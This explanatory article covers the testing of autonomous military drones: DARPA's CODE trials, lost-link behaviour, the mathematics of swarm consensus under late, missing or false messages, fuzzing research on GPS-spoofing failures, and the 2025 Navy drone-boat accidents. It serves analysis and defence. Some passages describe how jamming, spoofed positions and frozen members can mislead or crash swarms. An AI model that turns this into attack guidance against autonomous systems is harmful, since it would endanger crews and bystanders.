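Flying home is little use if the mission takes place where the enemy jams radios all day. DARPA's programme Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE, developed software that lets a team of aircraft continue a shared mission with little communication. Until then, each aircraft had needed at least one operator, and one that lost contact fell back on its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). CODE allowed one person to command several aircraft. If contact failed, the aircraft exchanged brief messages, divided the tasks among themselves and changed their plans when new threats or targets appeared. (Late or missing messages between aircraft can themselves upset a group, a problem with its own mathematics.)

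To test how an aircraft behaves when out of contact with its operators, engineers had to cut off its communications and satellite navigation in flight without losing the aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed the White Force Network to do this. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) explains how it worked.

The live part of each test used RQ-23 Tigersharks, propeller-driven drones carrying the CODE software on an extra computer. The virtual part used simulated Tigersharks running the same software on the ground. The constructive part included tanks, trucks and jammers that existed only in the simulation. All data entering or leaving the CODE software on a real aircraft passed through the White Force Network, which could change, delay or delete it.

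To simulate radio jamming, computers on the ground tracked the real aircraft and worked out which were within range of an imaginary jammer. The onboard part of the network then removed incoming messages before the CODE software could process them, so the software had to act as though the radio had failed, although it still worked normally.

Simulating the jamming of satellite navigation was more complicated, because the autopilot needed satellite navigation to fly safely. The network gave the CODE software a position with a growing error, like that of an aircraft navigating by its motion sensors alone, and left the autopilot's data untouched. The network then had to correct the software's commands. For example, the false position might be 300 metres too far east when the software ordered the aircraft to a point 1,300 metres east of its start. Under real jamming, the autopilot would have the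 same error and stop after 1,000 metres. With true data it would fly the full 1,300, so the network would subtract 300 from the command.

These changes had to reach the software within one of its decision cycles, or it might act on information that no longer matched the other aircraft's. The network therefore updated its simulated sights and signals more than 50 times a second. The ground computers could not send a complete picture that quickly by radio, so they sent short reports and the onboard computer filled in the details.

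For the next round of tests, the designers planned to insert simulated targets into a real aircraft's sensor data. They could also delete a real truck from the data after a simulated missile had "destroyed" it. The network made these changes to the list of targets that the recognition software produced from the camera's images, because creating realistic images in flight would have been much harder. The simulated targets therefore tested how the aircraft responded to a tank on the list, but not whether it could recognise a tank in the images.

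Safety equipment also limited the tests. A separate computer passed on only permitted commands from the CODE software and blocked any order to end the flight by destroying the aircraft. A switch monitored the real radio link between the Tigershark and its pilot on the ground. If that link failed for longer than a set time, the switch disconnected the CODE software and the aircraft followed its ordinary lost-link procedure. This was sensible, but it meant that CODE, which was designed to work without contact, could fly the aircraft only while the pilot's link was working.

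### The CODE trials

The first CODE flights with the network took place at China Lake, California, in April and May 2017. According to GovCon Wire's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests*, two companies' teams tested competing versions of the software, with two real and four virtual aircraft flying together. Scheidt and colleagues report that the network met its requirements. One of the most persistent problems was keeping the firewall and network settings consistent from one computer to the next.

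The larger 2018 trials lasted three weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes missions with up to six live and 24 virtual aircraft. A human commander gave the aircraft their objectives. They then had to navigate, and search for and attack targets protected by simulated air defences, including some targets that appeared without warning. For extended periods, the aircraft had no communications with their commander and no satellite navigation.

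DARPA reported that the aircraft shared information efficiently, coordinated their tactics and accomplished their objectives without live human direction. This is good evidence that the software could handle the kind of mission it was built for. But the announcement doesn't give the number of missions, a success rate or a comparison with aircraft that followed a fixed plan, so readers cannot calculate how often the team would fail.

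In February 2019, six Tigersharks flew four demonstration runs at Yuma. DARPA reported up to 14 virtual aircraft alongside them, whereas Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* gives 24. DARPA described the missions as successful. Even if the runs had been a random sample of real operations, four successes could not have ruled out, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of just over 50 per cent.

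The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft eventually meant to carry the software, so DARPA scaled down the simulated threats to match. If a missile's range shrinks as much as the aircraft's speed, the software has the same time to react. But some conditions were not scaled down, such as the wind, which pushes a slow aircraft much further off course than a fast one.

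The method also simplified the jamming. In the 2017 design, an aircraft lost satellite navigation whenever it came within a certain distance of the jammer, whereas hills and the aircraft's own body can block a real jammer's signal. The simulated loss caused a gradual drift rather than the plausible false position that a spoofer would supply. An aircraft that copes well with losing satellite navigation might still follow a spoofed signal.

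The lack of an active enemy was a larger gap. DARPA (2016) had planned for the final phase to include an "active, unpredictable adversary". The 2018 announcement mentions simulated defences and unexpected threats, but no opposing team free to study the aircraft and look for weaknesses. Scheidt and colleagues had warned that statistical tests alone would miss what such an enemy might devise.

### Return home or continue?

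An aircraft that always returns when it loses contact is easy to test and for other people to plan around. Air traffic controllers can clear its path, and its operators know where to wait. When the Fire Scout lost contact near Washington in 2010, returning was clearly the right behaviour, and the only problem was that the aircraft failed to do so.

An enemy can also plan around a predictable response to a lost link. Under the Shadow's procedure, 15 seconds of jamming would send the aircraft to its holding point. If the jamming reached it there for an hour, it would stop its engine and parachute to the ground. This is a reasonable way to protect people on an American test range, but in a war it would let anyone with a strong enough jammer end the mission and perhaps capture the aircraft. If ordinary faults break the link on one mission in 50, a rule that makes the aircraft return would end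 2 per cent of missions early, but it would end all of them early if an enemy could break the link every time.

An aircraft can also continue along a fixed route. Its users can still predict its path, and jamming the operator's link won't turn it back. This works well for photographing a bridge, but the aircraft will miss a target that has moved and won't avoid a new missile battery on its route.

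CODE's aircraft could change their plans, so they could deal with both problems. But testers would then have to check the choices the aircraft might make wherever they were, as well as their route home. Because the aircraft could continue the mission without contact, an enemy would lose the easiest way to defeat them, which is to jam them so that they fly home. The enemy might instead set out decoys to lure them away from the real target, or switch on a radar to make them take a longer route.

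Designers can combine the approaches. A patrol aircraft might keep searching a marked area for 20 minutes after losing contact, then go home, and never attack anything its operator had not already approved. Each added stage creates new transitions to test, but limiting where the aircraft patrols can remove others. If it never patrols on the far side of a forbidden area, the 108 cases fall to 72.

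A team like CODE's might also use its brief moments of contact to ask a human for a decision. According to Defense One's *The US Military's Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test*, this would probably not provide much control, because an armed drone with so little bandwidth could hardly send enough information for a commander to make an informed choice. The commander might be able to approve an attack with a short message, but would have little basis for refusing one without seeing the target.

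## Drone swarms that receive late, missing or false messages

When CODE's aircraft lost contact with their commander, they relied on messages from one another. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinates itself this way. Each drone acts partly on the others' messages, so a fault in one drone's messages can change the flight of others that are working properly.

Mathematicians have proved how simple swarms respond to late, missing and false messages, whatever the swarm's starting point. Test flights cannot prove this because they can cover only some of the possible starting points. But the drones in these proofs are much simpler than real ones, and researchers have found many ways to make more realistic swarms crash in simulators.

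### How a swarm agrees

Suppose four drones are flying in different directions and need to settle on one heading. Each can repeatedly compare its heading with those of its neighbours, meaning the drones it receives messages from, and turn a little towards them. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, write this rule for drone *i* as:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

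Here *x*ᵢ is the drone's heading, and the left side is how fast the heading changes. The sum covers all the drone's neighbours *j*, and the gain *a*ᵢⱼ sets how strongly the drone responds to each. With a gain of one, a drone turns at one degree per second for every degree of difference from each neighbour.

Suppose four drones apply the rule in rounds, starting with headings of 60, 80, 100 and 120 degrees. In each round, every drone receives the headings of all the others and turns towards each of those headings by a tenth of the difference. The drone at 120 differs from the others by 60, 40 and 20 degrees, which add up to 120, so it turns 12 degrees to 108. The others move to 72, 84 and 96. The average is still 90, but every drone is now 40 per cent closer to it. After ten rounds, all four are within a fifth of a degree of 90.

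Drones can agree on a position by applying the same rule to each coordinate. They would collide if they all went to the same point, so each aims for a fixed offset from its neighbours, such as 50 metres to the left. These offsets do not affect whether the group settles.

A swarm is stable if the disagreement between its drones shrinks towards zero, whatever values they start with. If messages arrive instantly and every link works in both directions, a swarm that follows this rule is stable as long as every drone is linked to every other, directly or through other drones.

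### Late messages

When messages are delayed, each drone responds to an out-of-date difference between its heading and the others'. Suppose a drone is heading 10 degrees to the right of the others and is turning left to match them. When it reaches the correct heading, its information still shows an error, so it keeps turning and overshoots. Successive overshoots get smaller if the delay is short, but larger if it is long.

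Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, found where one case turns into the other. If every link works in both directions and has the same delay τ, the group is stable only if:

τ < π / (2λₙ)

λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, a table with one row and one column for each drone. With unit gains, each drone's row contains its number of neighbours in its own column, −1 in each neighbour's column and 0 elsewhere. For four fully connected drones, the first row is 3, −1, −1, −1. The eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement fade when there is no delay. In this group, a drone that is one degree from the average differs from the other three by a total of four degrees, so it turns back at four degrees per second. Every pattern of disagreement therefore fades at a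 rate of 4, and the delay limit is π/8, or about 0.39 seconds.

With a delay of exactly 0.39 seconds, the drones would swing from side to side forever. With a delay of half a second, the swings would double in size about every two seconds, so a disagreement of one degree would grow to about 30 degrees in ten seconds.

The limit also depends on how many drones there are and how they are connected:

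| Group, with unit gains | Largest eigenvalue | Delay limit | Time for the slowest-fading disagreement to halve, without delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 drones, all connected | 4 | 0.39 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| 10 drones, all connected | 10 | 0.16 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 40 drones, all connected | 40 | 0.04 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 40 drones in a ring, each with two neighbours | 4 | 0.39 seconds | 28 seconds |

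A successful test of a small swarm can therefore be misleading. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, four fully connected drones would settle, but ten with the same software and radios would begin to swing, and the swings would double in size every 0.8 seconds.

Designers can raise the limit by lowering the gains, but the group then takes longer to agree. Halving the gains doubles the four-drone limit to 0.79 seconds. Designers can also remove links, though the ring shows how much this can slow agreement. Relying on a single hub is particularly risky. If 39 drones exchange messages only with one central drone, the limit is 0.04 seconds, as low as if all 40 were connected to each other. Olfati-Saber and colleagues advise against networks with such highly connected members.

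More information can also make a group unstable. In one worked example, each vehicle in a formation had comfortable safety margins on its own. The formation as a whole had much smaller margins but was stable, and it became unstable when one vehicle also began to use its position relative to one more member.

The 0.39-second limit applies when a drone's information about itself is as old as its information about the others. This happens, for instance, when a camera measures the gap to a neighbour and the software takes time to process the picture. If a drone instead compares late messages with its own current heading, four fully connected drones will settle whatever the delay, although a long delay slows them down. Testers therefore need to know how late the messages are and whether the software compares them with the drone's current heading or with an equally old one.

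### Missing messages

Hills, distance and jamming can break links between drones. A swarm can agree on a heading even if its drones are never all connected at once. For example, drone A might be able to reach B only in odd rounds, and B might be able to reach C only in even rounds. The three can still agree if, whenever two are in contact, both turn to the midpoint of their headings.

| Round | Working link | A | B | C |
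|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 60 | 80 | 120 |
| 1 | A and B | 70 | 70 | 120 |
| 2 | B and C | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | A and B | 82.5 | 82.5 | 95 |
| 4 | B and C | 82.5 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| 5 | A and B | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| 6 | B and C | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 |

A and C never exchange a message, but the gap between their headings falls from 60 degrees to less than two. Averaging can't move a drone's heading outside the current range, and A and C keep influencing each other through B, so the range keeps shrinking.

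Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proved a general version of this in 2003. All the drones end up on the same heading if the mission can be divided into periods of a fixed length and, in every period, the links that worked at some point together connect the whole group. In 2005, Moreau proved agreement under a looser condition with no fixed period, but Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that his result doesn't measure how quickly the group agrees. A swarm that reaches its target in ten minutes may therefore arrive before its drones agree.

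Missing messages can also change the heading the drones agree on. Suppose that in round 1, A hears B but B does not hear A. A turns to 70 degrees and B stays at 80. If every later message gets through as before, the group settles on 90 degrees instead of 86.7. After 10 kilometres, the drones would be almost 600 metres from where they would otherwise have been. Their user could correctly predict that they would agree, but not where they would go.

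If the links never reconnect the group, each part may settle on a different heading. A drone that stops hearing from another can't tell whether the other drone has crashed or is out of range. *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, by Jung, Ahad and colleagues, describes a swarm search program that could assign a task to a crashed drone and then wait indefinitely for it to finish. The agreement proofs do not cover such faults because they deal only with headings or similar values, not with which drone does which task.

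### False messages

One drone that never updates its value can draw the whole group to that value. Suppose three working drones start at headings of 60, 80 and 100 degrees, and a fourth has a frozen compass that always reports 180. In each round, every working drone turns towards each of the other three reported headings by a tenth of the difference. The working drones' average heading starts 100 degrees from the false one, and the gap shrinks by a tenth every round. It is under 10 degrees after 22 rounds and under one degree after 44.

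Adding more working drones only slows the swarm's drift towards the faulty drone's value. If 100 working drones each gave equal weight to every member of the swarm, including one frozen at a fixed value, they would still move halfway to that value in about 70 rounds. The swarm would be stable throughout, since the drones' disagreement would shrink as they all turned the wrong way. If two members were frozen at different values, the swarm would never agree.

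LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a remedy in which each drone ignores its most extreme neighbours. The designers first choose *F*, the largest number of false members that the swarm should withstand. In every round, each drone then does the following:

1. Sort the values received from its neighbours.
2. Discard the *F* highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
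3. Discard the *F* lowest values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
4. Move to an average of the remaining values and its own.

Suppose five drones all hear one another and *F* is one. Four have headings of 80, 90, 100 and 110 degrees, and the fifth always reports 180. The first round goes as follows:

| Drone | Own heading | Discards | Averages | New heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
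| A | 80 | 180 | 80, 90, 100, 110 | 95 |
| B | 90 | 80 and 180 | 90, 100, 110 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 80 and 180 | 90, 100, 110 | 100 |
| D | 110 | 80 and 180 | 90, 100, 110 | 100 |

Over the next few rounds, A moves up to 100 while the other three stay at 100. Without the discarding rule, all four would have turned to 112 in the first round and then drifted towards 180.

The drones did not have to work out which of them was sending false values. However, they also discarded a correct value, and settled on 100 although the average of the four working drones was 95. Discarding a correct value matters more when the unusual value is the important one, such as when only one drone has seen a missile battery ahead and turns sharply away. The others will treat its heading as an extreme and ignore it.

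The rule works only if the drones have enough links, and LeBlanc and colleagues proved exactly how many are enough when false members send the same value to everyone. For any two separate groups of drones within the swarm, either every drone in one of the groups must hear from at least *F* + 1 drones outside its own group, or at least *F* + 1 drones across the two groups must do so.

Five fully connected drones meet this condition even when *F* is two. Of any two separate groups of these drones, the smaller has at most two members, and each member receives messages from at least three drones outside the group. The five can therefore withstand two false members, but only one if false members can send different values to different neighbours.

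A network can have many links and still fail to reach agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight members in two groups of four, each connected to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other. If *F* is two and the groups start with different values, every member discards the only two values it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree, even though no member is false.

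Checking the condition means examining every pair of groups within the network. Five drones have only 90 such pairs, but 20 have about 1.7 billion, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check an arbitrary network. Designers can avoid this check by starting with a small network that meets the condition and having each new drone listen to at least 2*F* + 1 existing members. Links can also drop out and return, provided the network meets the condition at regular intervals. In a simulation with 14 members, the researchers removed about half the links in nine rounds out of ten. The members still agreed, but took longer.

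### What the proofs assume

A proof about a swarm covers every starting value, but only for drones that behave as the proof assumes. The simplest proofs treat each drone as a point that changes its value at exactly the rate the rule sets. Real aircraft have momentum and can only turn so sharply. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) applies the discarding rule to drones that control their acceleration, which is more realistic. Its guarantee requires a better-connected network. For five fully connected drones, the guarantee covers one false member but not two.

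The delay limit assumes that every link has the same known delay. On a real radio network, delays change from moment to moment, and when radios resend lost messages, those messages arrive late. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) extends the discarding rule to delayed messages and to messages relayed by other drones. Relaying also lets a swarm work with fewer direct links.

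The number of drones reporting false values must not exceed *F*. If *F* is one and two of five drones report 180 degrees, each working drone discards one false value but includes the other in its average, so the group drifts towards 180 as before. A limit of one or two is reasonable for independent faults, such as frozen compasses. It is much less reasonable if all the drones have the same design, because a signal that deceives one may also deceive the others.

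The discarding rule guarantees only that the working drones stay within the range of their own starting values. A false member can still influence where in that range they settle. LeBlanc and colleagues note that this is acceptable if every value in the range is acceptable. That condition fails if a hill lies straight ahead at 90 degrees and some drones plan to pass it at 60 degrees and others at 120. Both plans are safe, but the average leads into the hill. Ordinary averaging also fails for headings on either side of north, since the average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, which is due south.

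Positions raise a similar problem because they have two or three coordinates. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) notes that the original proofs cover only single numbers, and calls it naive to apply the rule separately to each coordinate. For example, if three drones are at the corners of a triangular clearing, a position can be within their range of east-west and north-south values but still lie outside the triangle, among the trees.

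The basic proofs also ignore collisions. A real swarm has to avoid obstacles and keep its drones apart while they reach agreement. Designers add rules for this, and the rules can conflict. No general theorem covers all the combinations, so researchers look for failures by experiment.

### Searching for failures under false position data

Fuzzing means automatically trying many disturbed inputs to see which ones cause a failure. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, June 2026) applied it to swarms in which one drone received a slightly false position. That drone followed all its rules and reported the false position to the others as its true one.

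The researchers tested two well-known swarm algorithms in a simulator called SwarmLab. The Vicsek algorithm keeps drones in formation as they fly to a destination, and researchers had previously used it to fly 30 real drones. In SwarmLab, it had to guide a swarm past one obstacle to a point 233.5 metres away. The Olfati-Saber algorithm, which is better suited to exploring, had to guide a swarm around 14 obstacles in a square area 300 metres across. Without false data, none of the simulated drones collided.

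Yao and colleagues then made one drone's position wrong by 5 or 10 metres. Such small errors can pass for ordinary satellite-navigation error, and many detection methods ignore them. The fuzzing program looked for cases in which some other drone crashed or stopped making progress, and did not count crashes that the deceived drone caused directly. It tried 100 missions for each combination of algorithm, swarm size and error, and found a failure in the following percentages of them:

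| Algorithm and position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 metres | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| Vicsek, 10 metres | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 metres | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 metres | 75 | 99 | 100 |

The average was 60.2 per cent for Vicsek and 86.5 per cent for Olfati-Saber. Larger swarms did worse in these tests because they were more crowded, which gave each drone more others to hit. This contradicts the common expectation that a swarm becomes more robust as it grows, although a larger swarm may well survive the loss of a few members more easily.

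The failures came from conflicts between rules. When the deceived drone appeared to move away, the formation rule pulled its neighbours after it. If a neighbour was passing an obstacle, this pull could be stronger than the push away from the obstacle, and the neighbour crashed into the obstacle. The Olfati-Saber algorithm gave more priority to avoiding obstacles, but this sometimes made a drone stop in front of one, and another drone then crashed into the stopped drone.

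These percentages come from a deliberate search for failures, so they do not measure how often swarms would fail in service. The program's guided search is closer to what an enemy would do than a random search is. With five drones, the Vicsek algorithm and a 10-metre error, an earlier version of the program found failures in 49 per cent of missions, while a random search found them in 8 per cent.

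The earlier version had also found no failures in the Olfati-Saber algorithm. It could find problems, since it averaged 48.8 per cent on Vicsek, but its model of how drones influence one another did not suit Olfati-Saber, and its search method could overshoot the harmful cases. The new version found failures in most Olfati-Saber missions. A tester who had stopped after the first search might have concluded that Olfati-Saber was the safer of the two algorithms.

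The discarding rule would probably help little against these errors, since a position that is off by 5 metres may not be extreme compared with the others. Yao and colleagues also argue that methods for reaching agreement despite dishonest members do not address the problem. Those methods detect a member that sends conflicting messages to different drones, but here every drone receives the same false position, so the drones already agree on it.

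Earlier work had shown that these conflicts are common. In simulation, Jung and colleagues disturbed swarms running four different algorithms by flying extra drones near them. They found 42 flaws, all of which the algorithms' developers confirmed. Each repair worked by itself, but when the researchers combined all the repairs to one algorithm, two conflicted, and neither fixed its flaw until the researchers adjusted the settings. They also found code coverage especially uninformative for swarms, because a few runs execute most of the program, yet the same instructions produce very different results at different distances and speeds.

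### From simulators to real drones

Yao and colleagues did not fly real drones. They had no equipment for transmitting false satellite signals, so they changed the position data in software. They also kept the size of the error constant, left out wind and used missions of fixed length with obstacles in fixed places. Their results are strong evidence that the two algorithms can fail in this way, but much weaker evidence of how often a real swarm would.

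Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, studied how false data affects ORCA and GLAS, two algorithms that robots use to avoid one another. They kept the false data within the range of normal sensor error and tested its effects in a simple simulator, in a more detailed one and on Crazyflies, which are palm-sized research drones. A single false input could push robots off course or make them collide, and the researchers traced these problems to five design flaws.

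Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, disturbed simulated swarms in a different way, by flying an extra drone close to them without touching them. They tested three algorithms, with swarms of 4 to 20 drones. Without interference, 2 to 6 per cent of missions failed. When their program chose where the extra drone flew, between 52 and almost 100 per cent failed, depending on the algorithm, the size of the swarm and the search method. They then reproduced some of the failures with real Crazyflie drones.

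One swarm algorithm, designed for search and rescue, had no rule to keep the drones apart. They all took off from the same point, and in the first 200 trials every failed mission ended in a collision between drones in the swarm. The designers had not counted such collisions as failures, and simulated drones can pass through each other unless collisions are programmed in.

When a simulated failure also happens on a real drone, the cause is probably in the algorithm and not only in the simulator. Testing even a tiny drone is useful for this, because a larger one running the same rules would have the same conflict between those rules. But the larger drone may fail more or less often, because it is heavier and takes longer to turn, flies further from its neighbours and may have better sensors. Each of these differences could change the likelihood of a crash.

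### Secure links and navigation without satellites

Better equipment can prevent many late, missing and false messages. A Hoover Institution article on communications for future swarms describes three technologies that might help. Narrow beams of light can carry messages between drones, and are much harder than radio to intercept or jam. Some drones already use them to communicate with the ground, but links between drones are at an early stage. Sensitive magnetic or gravity sensors could let a drone find its position without satellites, by comparing small variations in the Earth's magnetic or gravitational field with a map. Engineers are still developing the sensors and making the first maps. Quantum key distribution would let drones share encryption keys in a way that reveals any interference. It works over fibre-optic cables, but its use through open air has mostly been limited to experiments.

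Encryption and authentication can show that a message came from a member of the swarm and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that it is true. The deceived drone in the experiments by Yao and colleagues would have sent its false position with a valid signature, as would a drone with a frozen compass.

Navigation without satellites addresses the source of that false position. Yao and colleagues recommend comparing satellite positions with other sensors, and a drone that carried a magnetic map could detect when the satellite position disagreed with the map. But the map and its sensor would also have errors, and in a crowded swarm an error of 5 metres was often enough to cause a crash. Designers would still have to find out how the swarm behaves when a position is slightly wrong.

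Drones can also check one another by measuring the distances between them. If two drones report positions 50 metres apart but measure 60 metres between them, at least one report is wrong, though the measurement does not show which. *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (2023) finds that reported positions and distances between pairs are not enough alone to identify a drone that reports false positions, and proposes a more elaborate method.

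Some defences also change the network that the swarm's stability depends on. A narrow optical beam reaches one neighbour at a time, while a radio broadcast reaches every drone in range. To withstand two false members under the discarding rule, each drone must hear from at least four others, so it might need four optical terminals or have to switch quickly between neighbours. Switching would delay some messages. Any time encryption adds to a message also counts towards the delay limit.

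The Hoover Institution's article suggests a simpler arrangement that could enter service sooner, in which one expensive drone sends instructions by light to many cheap ones. The cheap drones would need only basic receivers and would not have to reconcile differences with one another. But a leader that never adjusts to its followers is mathematically the same as the drone with the frozen compass. The others go wherever it sends them, even when its own position is wrong.

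## Drone boats off California and drones in Ukraine

Yao and colleagues crashed their swarms only in a simulator. The US Navy had problems with real drone boats in three events off California between May and July 2025.

The boats were part of a hurried effort to build large autonomous forces. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme to buy thousands of drones and the software to control them. Reuters reported that US military leaders wanted to use swarms to hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. Ukraine had already driven back Russia's Black Sea Fleet with drone boats, but people steered most of them by remote control. The US Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command.

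The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to write software to coordinate the drones. Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) reports that the goal is swarms of "hundreds or thousands" of drones. Anduril said in its announcement, *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (ASDNews, 2024), that its software, Lattice, would coordinate drones even where communications and satellite navigation were unavailable.

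### Three incidents in three months

In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked through the night to tow them ashore, finishing at 9 a.m. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which also summarizes the investigation, gives the number of idled boats as more than a dozen.

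The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a follow-up report, four sailors disagreed and complained of safety violations and misleading guidance from Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour when the drone boat's engine started. The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy preliminarily found that the drone boat had received an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault caused the command.

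In July, one drone boat stalled during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best models. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the first on its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and identified the boats' makers as the rivals Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat drifting without power and a black one approaching at high speed.

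| Incident | Established | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| May | Boats rejected their inputs, idled and needed towing | What was wrong with the inputs, and why so many boats rejected them |
| 23 June | A command started the engine of a boat under tow | Whether a person or a technical fault was behind the command |
| July | A boat stalled and another hit it at speed | Why the first boat stalled and why the second did not avoid it |

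A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from a mix of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. One anonymous source is weak evidence, although the Navy's finding about the June command is consistent with the source's account.

After the July collision, the DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats. Reuters learned of the pause from two people. The Pentagon would not say what had caused the accidents, so the pause does not show that L3Harris's software was at fault. The company said it stood behind the product's safety.

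### When stopping is dangerous

Idling is a sensible response to commands a boat cannot accept if it is alone on an empty range. The boat slows down and drifts until someone collects it. In a group, an idling boat becomes an obstacle to the others.

Suppose 30 boats travel in a line, 100 metres apart, at 10 metres per second (about 20 knots). One idles and coasts 30 metres before it stops. The boat behind will hit it in 13 seconds unless it turns or slows. If every boat reports its status once every five seconds, the boat behind should learn of the problem within five seconds, which leaves at least eight to react. But if two reports in a row are lost, the third may come too late. A boat that idles because its communications software has failed may send no reports.

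Designers could make the whole group stop whenever one boat does. That prevents this kind of collision, but one faulty boat can then halt all the others. If each boat has a 1 per cent chance of idling needlessly on a trip, a group of 30 has a 26 per cent chance of stopping at least once.

Recovery also becomes harder when many boats stop for the same reason. If a support vessel can tow two boats at a time and each round trip takes an hour, it can bring in a single boat in an hour but needs 15 hours to bring in 30 boats. Testers who had tried the idle response on one boat at a time would have had no reason to plan for such a long recovery.

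The June accident showed that towing has its own risks. Starting the engine is normal for a free boat but dangerous for one attached to another vessel. Drone makers face a similar problem when a radio link returns while someone is holding the aircraft. A switch that physically disconnects the engine during a tow would protect the crew whether the unwanted command came from a person or from software.

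A boat could instead respond to trouble by steering to an agreed waiting area, out of the others' way. But it would need a working engine and accurate position data to get there, and a boat that is rejecting its inputs may have neither. In wartime, stopping also gives the enemy a chance to capture the machine. In September 2026, Iran captured an older Anduril underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* that it had been "dead in the water" beforehand.

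### Faults between two companies' software

A drone boat may run software from at least two companies. The builder's software controls the engine and rudder, while another company's software determines where the boat should go and sends it orders. The U.S. Navy encourages this arrangement because it can then replace one supplier without replacing the boat. One of its prototypes accepted other companies' software through standardised interfaces, according to the Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025).

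An interface standard ensures that both programs use the same format for an order such as "speed 10". It may not specify how long the boat should wait for the next order, or what it should do if none comes. The companies can then each test their own product thoroughly while making different assumptions about these points.

In an invented example, a boat idles if it receives no order for one second. Its builder tests it with a computer that sends ten orders a second. Another company's software gives orders to each boat in turn, taking a fifteenth of a second per boat. That company tests its software with four boats, so each gets an order about every quarter of a second. Both tests succeed. With 30 boats, however, each waits two seconds for its next order, so they all idle. Both products meet their own specifications, and the problem appears only with more than 15 boats.

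Nobody has shown that this happened in May, but the example illustrates why a successful test of one boat is little evidence of how a fleet will behave. The Navy's prototype had passed its "single-agent" assessment, a test of one boat's autonomy, by November 2024. The DIU then bought eight more boats to help develop software for groups of them.

The number of combinations grows quickly here as well. Two types of boat and three companies' control software make six pairings. If each product has two versions, there are 24 pairings, and a mixed fleet may contain several of them at once. An update to any one product changes several pairings that testers have already checked.

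*Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that groups of autonomous systems have weaknesses that testing one system alone may not reveal. It describes an imaginary attack by two loitering munitions from different manufacturers. One identifies the target as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly troop carrier, and jamming prevents them from contacting a human. They can still communicate with each other, but nobody has decided which identification should take precedence.

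CNAS recommends behavioural standards that would serve the same purpose for machines as shared procedures do for human crews. One standard might require any boat that stops to announce it, and every other boat to stay at least 100 metres away. CNAS also wants manufacturers to share simulation tools so that they can test their products against each other's before using them together at sea. Such simulations would probably have been the cheapest way to find a fault like the one in the example, since simulating 30 boats costs little more than simulating four.

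Companies have continued to combine their products. In October 2026, Anduril and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai demonstrated Lattice working with HD Hyundai's ship software off California, according to Naval News' *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy* (2026). US forces have also begun to use drone boats in operations. *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight* (Altman, 2026) reports that a Saronic Corsair recently rescued the pilot of a crashed F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The Navy's top admiral, Daryl Caudle, considers moving such boats across an ocean and keeping them running in combat a large challenge.

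### American drones under Russian jamming

The boats failed without an enemy. In Ukraine, US-made drones had to operate against Russian forces that were deliberately jamming them.

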